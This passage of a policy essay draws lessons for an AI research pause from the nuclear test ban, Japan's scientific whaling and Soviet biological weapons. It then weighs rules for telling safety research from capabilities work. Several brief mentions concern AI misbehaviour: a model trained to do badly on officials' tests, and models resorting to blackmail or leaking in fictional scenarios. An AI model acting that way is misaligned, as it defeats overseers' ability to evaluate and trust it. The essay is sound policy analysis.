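The experiments also helped weapons designers. Los Alamos used some of them to measure how nuclear material behaves under extreme pressure, which designers need to know to predict either an accident or an intended explosion. Much of the laboratory's testing expertise had dispersed less than a year into the moratorium, and the programme rebuilt some of it before full tests resumed. The four-tenths of a pound came from an experiment on a modified unboosted weapon. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, infer from the Los Alamos record that at least one experiment, possibly this one, was used to develop a small battlefield warhead.

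Such small yields are informative because a chain reaction grows exponentially. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Hydronuclear Testing or a Comprehensive Test Ban?* describes an idealised plutonium weapon in which the number of neutrons multiplies by about 2.7 every hundred-millionth of a second. The energy released equals that of a kilogram of TNT after about 40 of these steps and a kiloton, a million times as much, after 53. In a development experiment, the designer removes some of the nuclear material so that the reaction grows more slowly, measures its growth, and calculates what the full weapon would do.

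But the hydrogen in a boosted warhead doesn't begin to fuse until the yield reaches about 300 tons. Hydronuclear experiments stay far below that yield, so they contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new boosted weapons, as Thorn and Westervelt put it. They are more useful for designing simpler bombs of the kind a new nuclear state might build.

### From five exemptions to none

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. The five recognised nuclear powers met privately to agree on "activities not prohibited", but each wanted a different limit. The yields in the table come from *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. These figures are partly second-hand because the five never discussed them openly in the main negotiations. China's figure is a guess at what it would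 have wanted if the others had insisted on a threshold. The last column draws mostly on Cochran and Paine.

| Country | Yield it wanted to allow | What a designer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | Whether a warhead is one-point safe, and how a chain reaction starts |
| Britain | About 45 kg | Much the same, from fewer explosions and with clearer measurements |
| Russia | 10 tons | How to make pure fission weapons lighter for their yield |
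| France | 100–300 tons | Something about how a new boosted design performs |
| China | Perhaps 500 tons | Whether a new small warhead works |

All five countries could describe their limit as necessary for safety or reliability, although the highest limit was about 280,000 times the lowest. The American limit came from the one-point safety standard. France needed a higher limit to get data for computer simulations it had not yet perfected.

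Britain and France also proposed an explicit exemption for safety tests in "exceptional circumstances", perhaps one every five or ten years. The other three nuclear powers and the states without nuclear weapons opposed it because nobody could verify that a country wasn't using its safety tests to improve its weapons. India and Pakistan said, in effect, that a state with an unsafe weapon should get rid of it. Britain and France withdrew the proposal in April 1995.

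The private talks on yields continued, and pressure grew in Washington for a looser limit. Eisenhower had accepted a limit of one pound, and President Carter's officials had settled on 100 pounds when they prepared for test-ban talks in the late 1970s. By June 1995 the Pentagon and its allies in the administration were pressing for 500 tons, about a million times Eisenhower's limit, while the official American position in Geneva was still 1.8 kilograms.

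Events that summer made any threshold hard to defend. China had tested a bomb in May, days after other governments agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. In June France announced a new series of tests in the Pacific, and people around the world boycotted French wine. States without nuclear weapons complained that a threshold would give the nuclear powers another privilege. On 4 August the JASON group, a panel of scientists that advises the American government, reported that explosions below a kiloton would be only marginally useful for keeping existing weapons safe.

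Verification had also become an argument against allowing very small explosions. In 1994 supporters of hydronuclear experiments had said that the treaty should allow such explosions because nobody could reliably detect them. Opponents now replied that preparations for a legal experiment would look much like preparations for an illegal test, so an exemption would make cheating easier and accusations more frequent.

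France accepted a complete ban on 10 August, and the next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Britain followed in September, and China and Russia the next spring. To win the support of his own weapons laboratories, Clinton promised them long-term funding and kept the ability to resume testing. He also said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify that a critical weapon was safe or reliable. Britain and Russia attached similar conditions, and France had already recorded its own interpretation of the withdrawal clause. So the nuclear powers gave up the right to conduct safety tests under the treaty but kept a right to leave it over safety concerns. This is better for a ban than an exemption for safety tests, because a state that leaves has to announce it and accept the consequences.

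### Peaceful nuclear explosions

China also wanted to exempt nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried such explosions and given them up after seeing few economic benefits. China argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals should not renounce a technology that might prove useful. But a device for a peaceful explosion is essentially a bomb. India described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful, and in 1998 it tested devices that it openly called weapons.

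China proposed allowing only the five recognised nuclear powers to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions, under international monitoring, to prevent other countries from following India's example. India proposed an amendment to include any member that had already conducted one, which would have covered India. UNIDIR thinks India wanted to be recognised as a nuclear power and to make trouble for China, and didn't expect the amendment to be accepted.

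Iran suggested a compromise under which a state could apply to carry out a nuclear explosion and proceed if it proved real civilian benefits and four-fifths of the members agreed. Several delegations liked this because they expected no application to succeed. Campaigners pointed out that a state would first have to do research to support its application, so weapons laboratories could legally design nuclear devices even if no explosion was ever approved.

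Canada and China eventually found compromise wording. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but a member can ask a review conference to consider allowing peaceful ones. Every member at the conference would have to agree, and every member of the treaty would then have to agree to an amendment. China could say that it had kept the possibility open, though everyone else could be fairly sure that peaceful explosions would not be allowed.

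### What zero yield leaves open

Weapons laboratories can still legally do a good deal of research under the test bans. In subcritical experiments, they use explosives to compress an amount of plutonium too small for a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States held 13 of these between 1997 and the end of 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* (2001), and Russia reportedly held several. Computer simulation is also legal, although Indonesia proposed banning it. The American government has used simulation and other non-explosive methods since 1994 to certify that its weapons work.

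The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it doesn't define an explosion or contain the words "zero yield". India had proposed a definition that covered any release of nuclear energy from compressing nuclear material, but Western diplomats ridiculed its drafting, and China later dropped similar wording. A government that wanted to resume hydronuclear experiments could therefore argue, as Eisenhower's officials did, that they aren't explosions, but it would have to contradict what all five nuclear powers said in 1995 and 1996.

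The present dispute is mainly about facts. American officials accuse China of a secret test on 22 June 2020, citing a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan, and say China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China calls the charge "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion, and the treaty's own organisation detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test. But *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the organisation's monitors can detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more. An American official told the Senate in March 2026 that China's tests would be in the hundreds of tons, which may be too small for the network to detect.

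On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to help improve the detection of nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion imitated the muffled kind of test that China is alleged to conduct.

Inspectors on the ground might settle such disputes, but they can't go until the treaty enters into force, as Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, told the Russian journalist Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. For that to happen, 44 named countries must ratify it, and 35 of them have, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. The American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, days after Secretary of State Madeleine Albright acknowledged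 in her *Opening Remarks* (1999) that low-yield tests might escape detection. China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century, though that may change. In October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and in March 2026 his officials had not decided what this meant and would not rule out full underground explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*.

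### What carries over to AI research

The Los Alamos researchers were sincerely working on safety, but their experiments also preserved bomb designers' skills. The negotiators in Geneva found no way to allow the safety work without also helping weapons design, so they set a limit that applies regardless of an experiment's purpose. An inspector who found evidence of a nuclear explosion would not need to know the reason for it. A flat limit on training computation would have the same advantage over treaties that allow or ban research according to its purpose.

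Zero was an unusually convenient limit, though, because physicists can tell whether a chain reaction sustains itself. AI training has no equivalent threshold, and a ban on all of it would stop most alignment research. The nuclear powers could also do without safety tests. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and its advisers thought that small explosions would add little. Alignment researchers are far from that position, and according to Amodei they have only recently had models worth studying.

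A country that violates a test ban with only small nuclear explosions learns little about the most advanced weapons. Small AI experiments can be far more valuable, as Barnett's study of training innovations showed, so a good deal of capabilities research would continue under a flat limit on experiment size unless the limit was very low.

Seismometers can also detect a large enough nuclear explosion from far outside the country that caused it. An AI treaty would have no equivalent and would depend on inspectors from the first day, and the negotiators of 1958 could not agree on inspections.

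## Research exemptions in the whaling and biological weapons treaties

The treaties on whaling and biological weapons allow some otherwise forbidden activities if they have a good purpose, whereas the nuclear test ban forbids nuclear explosions whatever their purpose. Japan hunted whales in the Antarctic for 27 seasons under an exemption for scientific research before an international court ruled against Japan. The Soviet Union hid the largest biological weapons programme in history behind a civilian drug enterprise, and the biological weapons treaty gave nobody the power to inspect it.

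### Permits to kill whales

Under Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, a government may give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits it "thinks fit". Whales killed under these permits are exempt from the convention's other rules. The government must report its permits to the International Whaling Commission, which runs the treaty, and show its plans beforehand to the commission's Scientific Committee, which can criticise them but can't veto them. The article also requires the whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so they may sell the meat. The exemption was fairly harmless in 1946, when anyone who wanted whale meat could hunt commercially.

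The whaling treaty's research exemption became valuable after 1982, when the commission adopted a moratorium that set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan opted out by objecting, but withdrew its objection in 1986. According to Australia, it did so under threat of American trade sanctions. The moratorium bound Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA.

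The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) records that in 1983 a Japanese official described the government's goal as "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan complained that Australia had taken such remarks out of context. It also had a plausible explanation for the timing of its research programme. The case for the moratorium was that there was too little data to manage whaling properly, and the programme was meant to collect more.

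JARPA's whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 seasons. Australia said the programme's main aim was to estimate how many minke whales die of natural causes each year, which mattered for the commission's method of setting catch limits. In 1994 the commission agreed to replace that method. Australia said the new method didn't need the figure, but Japan disagreed, and JARPA continued for another 11 seasons.

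### JARPA II on paper and at sea

Japan began a second programme, JARPA II, in 2005. Its aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track changes in whale populations, and improve how the commission manages minke whales. The plan roughly doubled the catch of minke whales and added two larger species. Japan started before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing JARPA, so 63 of the committee's participants refused to review the new plan.

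| Species | Planned catch per year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, give or take 10 per cent | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after a two-year trial | None |

By the time of the trial, the whalers had killed about 3,600 minke whales for JARPA II. Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the programme's aims. One used data from seven whales and the other from two. Japan had also sent eight papers to the Scientific Committee, but six were reports of the voyages.

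### The court's test

Australia sued Japan in May 2010. Japan first argued that judges can't assess scientific policy, so the court should ask only whether the decision to issue permits was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted the stricter test of whether the decision was objectively reasonable.

The court declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and a definite, achievable aim, but the judges thought these described good research rather than what the treaty meant by the term. They accepted that JARPA II was research in a broad sense. But the killing also had to be "for purposes of" research, which they judged by whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

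The court could apply this test without determining what officials intended. A government could have several motives, and could sell the meat to pay for the research, as long as the research alone justified the number of whales killed. Japan had to explain how its research justified that number. The court then considered seven aspects of the programme.

The International Court of Justice accepted that researchers could get some of the data only from dead whales. But it found no evidence that Japan had ever studied whether it could kill fewer by relying more on nonlethal methods such as tissue samples and satellite tags, which had improved a great deal in 20 years.

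Japan had more trouble defending the scale of the killing. It said JARPA II needed more minke whales than JARPA because the new programme was studying the ecosystem and competition between species. The judges found that the two programmes overlapped considerably and couldn't see how the differences accounted for the doubled catch.

Japan's choice of sample sizes was harder to justify. By its own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to give reliable results. It planned to collect data on those two species for 12 years but on minke whales for only six, although it wanted to use the data on all three in the same model. It gave the court two different reasons for the six-year period, which its own expert witness called "arbitrary". The judges thought this supported Australia's suspicion that Japan had first decided how many whales to catch and then chosen assumptions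 that produced that number.

Japan blamed the gap between planned and actual catches on a ship's fire and on sabotage by protesters. The court found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches, but catches had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan caught few fin whales partly because its main ship couldn't haul large whales aboard, and it spared the humpbacks at the request of the commission's chair. Yet it never revised the plan. It told the court that the smaller catches could still produce useful science. This damaged its case because it then had to explain why it had asked for 850.

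The remaining aspects also counted against Japan. JARPA II had no end date, although the commission's guidelines called for a timetable with intermediate targets. Its scientific output was small, and its researchers had worked little with other institutions, which was odd for a study of a whole ecosystem. Japan's expert replied that foreign scientists' objections to killing whales made cooperation difficult.

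On 31 March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Owada dissented, objecting to the majority's view of the convention and its method of interpretation.

The judges also had a remark that could serve as strong evidence that JARPA II was commercial whaling labelled as research. In 2012 the head of Japan's fisheries agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme "was necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". The judges used the remark only to reject Japan's argument that research whalers, unlike commercial ones, don't concentrate on valuable species. The case against JARPA II would have been nearly as strong without it.

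### What Japan did next

The order applied only to JARPA II, so Japan was free to design a better programme. It killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In late 2015 it began NEWREP-A, a new Antarctic programme to take 333 minke whales a year for 12 years, although an expert panel convened by the commission had said that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill any. The new quota was far below JARPA II's 850 but higher than the catches of 2010–11 and 2012–13, so the judgment may not have saved many whales.

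In October 2015 Japan also made another lawsuit harder by excluding disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In September 2018 the commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, and in December Japan announced that it was leaving the commission. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. Japanese whalers began hunting commercially in Japan's own waters the next day, and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

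### Germs for peaceful purposes

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, mainly with vaccines, while protective work includes masks and detectors. A laboratory can grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but nobody could justify tons of it. The convention sets no numerical limits, and Article I doesn't mention research. It also bans outright any weapons or equipment designed to spread germs for hostile purposes.

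Even governments that mean to comply can find it hard to distinguish defensive research from weapons development. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to find out how well it would work. This information is useful for preparing a defence, but a weapons designer would want it too. American officials disagreed about whether the project was legal.

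The Soviet Union clearly violated the convention, which it had helped to write. About a year after signing, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation making vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make some, which improved its cover, but its main business was developing weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, formerly its second-in-command, later said that it employed more than 30,000 people, about half the staff of the whole Soviet programme. Its factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced some 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year of war. Anyone who knew the factory's capacity could easily have seen that it violated Article I.

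Outsiders had an early clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the story plausible. The truth came largely from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts had a peaceful explanation for each item. Alibek, who had helped prepare the deception, left for the United States in 1992.

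That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before any foreigner had seen the main Russian military laboratories. The American government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Why the convention has no inspectors

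When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States didn't insist on inspections, because it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought such weapons had limited military use. Inspections would also have been difficult, because the same tanks can grow germs for vaccines or weapons, and a country can destroy its stock before a visit and grow another from a small sample in weeks.

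A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No member used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine and the council declined to investigate.

In 1995 governments began negotiating an addition to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required declarations and allowed visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. AI companies and governments could raise both objections to a research ban, and their concern about secrets would probably be sincere.

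The convention still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members have been discussing how to strengthen the convention in a working group that reports to a conference in 2027. The group is supposed to make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. At its next-to-last session, in August 2026, delegates made progress mainly on a system for reviewing new science and remained divided over controls on exports of biological materials and technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. They had five days of negotiation left to finish the whole report. Because members decide by consensus, any one of them can block a proposal for inspections.

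### Visible and hidden abuse

| | Japan's Antarctic whaling | Soviet biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Time under the treaty's exemption | 27 seasons, nine of them in JARPA II | 17 years, from the convention's entry into force in 1975 to 1992 |
| What outsiders could see | Research plans, catches and scientific papers | Very little before 1989 |
| Who could challenge it | The Scientific Committee, without power to stop it, and states that could sue in the court | Any member, but only before a council where the Soviet Union had a veto |
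| What ended it | A court order against JARPA II, then Japan's withdrawal from the convention | Defectors, diplomatic pressure and the collapse of the Soviet Union |

The court did not rule on JARPA, so it did not find all 27 seasons illegal. Still, the whaling case suggests that openness is not enough. Japan published its plans and counted its whales, and critics complained from the beginning, but the research continued for decades because Japan's own government decided what qualified. The Soviet program was hidden, so even a good judge would have had nothing to examine until Pasechnik defected. An AI treaty that allowed research based on its purpose would need a way to discover hidden projects, such as the whistleblowers and inspections in the MIRI plans, and someone other than a project's own government to judge the known ones.

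Japan's JARPA II produced some data that the Scientific Committee used, and the Soviet Union's Biopreparat made medicines. Both would have satisfied a rule that required only some real research or peaceful work.

### Judging an AI safety project

The court's test would work better for AI because it compares a project with its own stated aim. The company that wants its models to write better software might register its project as research on "oversight of AI-written code". Almost any work on coding could serve that aim, so a judge would first need a more exact question. The company might ask whether a weak model can find flaws that a stronger one has deliberately hidden. The weak model could fail to find them, and the judge would know what evidence to expect.

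The company would also have to explain why it needed to train a new model instead of testing existing ones, just as Japan should have explained why it couldn't use more tissue samples. The company would then have to justify the model's size and the number of training runs. A plan for 500 runs would look suspicious if 50 could answer the question. The company could sell a product based on the research, as Japan could sell whale meat, but it couldn't make the runs bigger to get a better product.

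Finally, the results would have to match the aim. If after a year the company had measured how well its model wrote code but hardly tested it on hidden flaws, the judge could reasonably conclude that the company was doing capabilities research. The same would be true if it had completed all the planned training but only a tenth of the safety tests. Honest failure should not count against the company, because a careful report that the weak model couldn't find the flaws would also answer the question.

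Alignment researchers would often find it hard to justify the scale of an experiment in advance. A statistician can estimate how many whales a study needs to detect a given change in the population, but no comparable formula exists for how many attempts it takes to discover a new training method. Chen and colleagues' AI agents tried 1,601 methods on ten alignment failures, and nobody could have said beforehand whether 200 would be enough. A strict judge would stop much exploratory work, while a lenient one would accept almost any number of attempts.

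The test also works best against relabelling. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had a clear question, used modest computation and published results that answered it, so it would probably have passed despite its large gain in capability. In whaling, the number of animals killed is a fair measure of the harm, so a limit based on scientific need also limits the harm. But a small AI experiment that is proportionate to its safety aim may reveal a method that makes every later model cheaper to train.

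Slow rulings would be another difficulty. The whaling case took three years and ten months from application to judgment, and the whalers kept hunting in the meantime. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall nearly seventyfold in that time. A pause should slow that improvement, but a judge would still have to rule before a project began, or be able to suspend it while hearing the case.

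The parties would also have to accept the jurisdiction of a court or panel. Australia could sue Japan because both countries had agreed in advance to let the court hear such disputes. Neither the United States nor China has a general agreement of that kind in force, so an AI treaty would have to establish jurisdiction itself. Japan changed the terms of its agreement in 2015, after losing the case, which suggests that a government that loses once will try to avoid being judged again. The treaty should therefore not let members withdraw from this jurisdiction while remaining in the agreement.

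## What a ban would have to cover

A ban on capabilities research needs a rule for deciding which safety research may continue. Officials could judge a project by its stated purpose, its methods, its measured effect on capability, the resources it uses or its location. A company that registers a coding project as "oversight of AI-written code" could get around all five criteria, and some of them would also block a lot of genuine safety research.

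### Stated purpose

Under a purpose rule, a team registers its aim and its plan, and officials allow the work if it serves safety. They could use the court's test from the whaling case to check that the plan fits the aim. Nearly everything safety researchers do today would qualify, so honest teams would lose little except open-ended exploration. The coding project would also qualify if the company wrote a sensible plan and ran the safety tests it promised.

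Some researchers already attach an "x-risk sheet" to their papers, a questionnaire in which they explain how the work reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. Defenders say it gives critics a specific claim to challenge. One critic compared it to the forms for student psychology experiments, saying that most people planned the study they wanted and adjusted the form just before the deadline.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) gives three reasons why the safety label is unreliable. People tend to count anything by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety research, companies use the label for good publicity, and researchers use it to get grants. Under a treaty, the incentive to use the label would be much stronger, because it would determine whether the work was allowed.

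"Safetywashing" has two meanings. By analogy with greenwashing, critics use it for companies that exaggerate their concern for safety, for example by publicising a safety team that has no power. Ren and colleagues use it for presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anybody means to mislead. The second meaning matters more for a ban, because a company can exaggerate its concern for safety without making its models better. Some people dislike the word. They argue that anyone can measure a factory's carbon emissions but nobody has an agreed measure of AI safety, so a person who makes the accusation may only prefer a different approach. Officials applying a purpose rule would also lack an agreed measure.

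Officials could make the rule stricter by requiring the main result to show what nobody can make a system do. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), alignment research has to show this, whereas mainstream AI research shows what a system can do. The coding company would then have to show that its model's oversight can't be fooled, and a higher coding score would not count. InstructGPT would probably have failed, since its main result was that people preferred its answers. But a company that conscientiously tested the oversight by attacking it could still keep the better coding model it had built for those attacks.

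### A list of approved methods

A treaty could extend the MIRI draft's whitelist of training methods to all safety research. Inspectors would then check a team's code against the list, regardless of the team's reasons for the research.

Negotiators could base a list of permitted research topics on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Some of its headings, such as system evaluations and loss-of-control risk assessment, could be used almost unchanged. But another, "Design and implementation: Building the system", describes most of what an AI company does. A list of topics would therefore be nearly as loose as a rule based on the purpose of the research, so the treaty would have to name particular methods.

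The coding company could then use an approved preference-training algorithm on hard programming problems. To prevent this, officials would have to approve the data as well. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher suggests limiting how much of the data AI systems may write, which models may write it, or which subjects it may cover. He expects improvements in data to be hard to define and detect.

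A list of permitted methods would keep honest researchers from using new ones, which are often what they most want to try. A list drawn up in 2016 would probably have left out training with human feedback. Officials could add methods later, but not as fast as AI agents can propose them.

### Measured effect on capability

Officials could instead ask whether a project makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues made the best-known attempt to separate safety from capability by measurement, though they judged benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) rather than projects.

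The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread, then calculated the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, called the first principal component. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation, because a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. A model's capability score is its total on that combination. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

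Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100 per cent means the reverse order. They scored every benchmark so that higher was safer. They call any correlation below 40 per cent low and, for comparison, cite one of about 82 per cent between the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams.

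| Benchmark or measure | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
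| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | It resists jailbreaks generated by a search program | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. A company could raise its score on those by training a bigger model, and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues argue that nobody can tell by reasoning alone which benchmarks have this problem. On one test of social bias, for example, the questions with enough information to answer had a correlation of 76.8 per cent, while the ambiguous ones had a correlation of −37.3 per cent.

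Later studies have found different relationships between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10 per cent between models' popularity with users and their safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable computer-using agents were generally safer on long tasks. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points and slightly lowered the safety score. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety are partly independent, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvement would predict.

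The answer also depends on which models and formulas the researchers choose. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether models would resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −44 per cent. With 40 models the correlation was −16 per cent, though the change could be due to chance. In another benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are dangerous. Scores correlated with general knowledge at 71 per cent if the formula gave credit for spotting danger, and at 16 per cent if it counted only the harmless records. An official who relied on such figures could reverse a decision by changing the formula.

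### Why a correlation doesn't show spillover

Even a stable correlation would not show that a particular project makes a model more capable. A safety project usually changes one thing about one model, but the models in these studies differ in size, data, design and training all at once, so the correlation describes only what stronger models tend to be like.

Ren and colleagues' own example is the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5 per cent. But suppose a model answers 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a 95 per cent chance of being right. Its Brier score is about 0.27, where lower is better. Training it to give 70 per cent instead improves the score to 0.21 without changing any answers. So a project can make a model's stated confidence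 more accurate, and improve a score that closely tracks capability, without making the model more capable.

The opposite mistake, allowing work that improves capabilities because it looks like safety research, is more dangerous. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes a training method that stopped more than 98 per cent of jailbreaks on average and preserved or improved the same models' scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Other kinds of safety training lowered those scores or had mixed effects. An official could not have predicted these differences from the jailbreak benchmarks' negative correlations with capabilities, which might have made any project on jailbreaks look harmless.

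*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) nevertheless proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation falls below a threshold. Its model also treats the correlation as the share of the money that advances capabilities, but a correlation of 80 per cent does not mean that 80 per cent of the work advances capabilities. The paper's more useful result is that once the share of money advancing capabilities passes a critical size, a bigger safety budget can't make up for it.

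An effect rule should therefore compare the same model before and after the work. To catch techniques like FlashAttention, it would have to measure cost as well as scores. Ren and colleagues doubt that a convention of holding the model constant would last, since researchers have often dropped such conventions in later work, but a treaty could at least make the comparison compulsory.

The coding company could test its method only on a small model, where some of the most valuable improvements hardly show. It could also train the model to do badly on the officials' tests. Scher warns that existing tests are unreliable when models can recognise them. Honest teams would lose any safety method that also worked well as a product. The rule could stop a team from using or publishing a discovery but not from making it, because somebody has to run the experiment before anyone can measure its effect.

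### Limits on resources

A resource rule limits equipment but lets researchers choose their questions. The strictest version would let safety teams run frozen models but not train anything. Inspectors could check this more easily than most definitions of forbidden research, because they would only need to distinguish training from inference. The coding company could still ask a frozen model to invent better training methods, then save those methods until the pause ended. Honest teams could not do preference training, robustness training or experiments like Anthropic's with flawed environments.

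A treaty could instead cap the total computation a team uses each year, since a limit on each run would allow any number of small runs. With 10²² FLOP a year, a team could carry out about eight studies the size of Chen and colleagues'. But half the training innovations that Barnett examined took about 10²¹ FLOP or less, not counting failed attempts, so the same allowance would be enough for ten of those. A cap low enough to prevent those innovations would also prevent the safety studies.

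### One international laboratory

The treaty could require all safety work that trains models to be done in one laboratory that the member states run jointly. The scientific preserves in the hardwired pause are a version of this. The main advantage is that the governors could control what leaves the laboratory, including any capability advances that come from the safety work.

The governors could release some results quickly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that certain safety advances give nobody much of a competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Tests for dangerous behaviour might qualify. Before releasing a new training method, the governors would have to decide whether its safety benefit outweighed the capability it would give everyone else.

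The coding company would apply for a place, so the laboratory would still need one of the other rules to decide whom to admit. The company's researchers could learn new methods there and remember them when they went home. The laboratory would also exclude people who couldn't move there or get clearance, and outside scientists would have trouble checking results they couldn't see. The governments in charge would hold the forbidden methods and the chips to use them, which would make leaving the treaty more attractive.

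### Six kinds of safety work

Preference training includes training on human feedback, and robustness training teaches a model to resist jailbreaks and other attacks. The table shows how the five rules would probably treat these and four other kinds of work.

| Safety work | Stated purpose | Approved methods | Measured effect | Resources | International laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Allowed | Known algorithms only | Forbidden if the model becomes more capable or cheaper to run | Small runs under a cap, none with frozen models | Inside only |
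| Process supervision | Allowed | Known versions only | Forbidden if it raises mathematics scores | Small runs under a cap, none with frozen models | Inside only |
| Interpretability on frozen models | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed anywhere |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but without fine-tuning if models are frozen | Allowed anywhere unless they involve training |
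| Robustness training | Allowed | Known methods only | Allowed if other scores don't rise | Small runs under a cap, none with frozen models | Inside only |
| AI-run alignment research | Allowed | Forbidden if the agents invent methods | Each method needs its own test | Small runs under a cap, ideas only with frozen models | Inside only |

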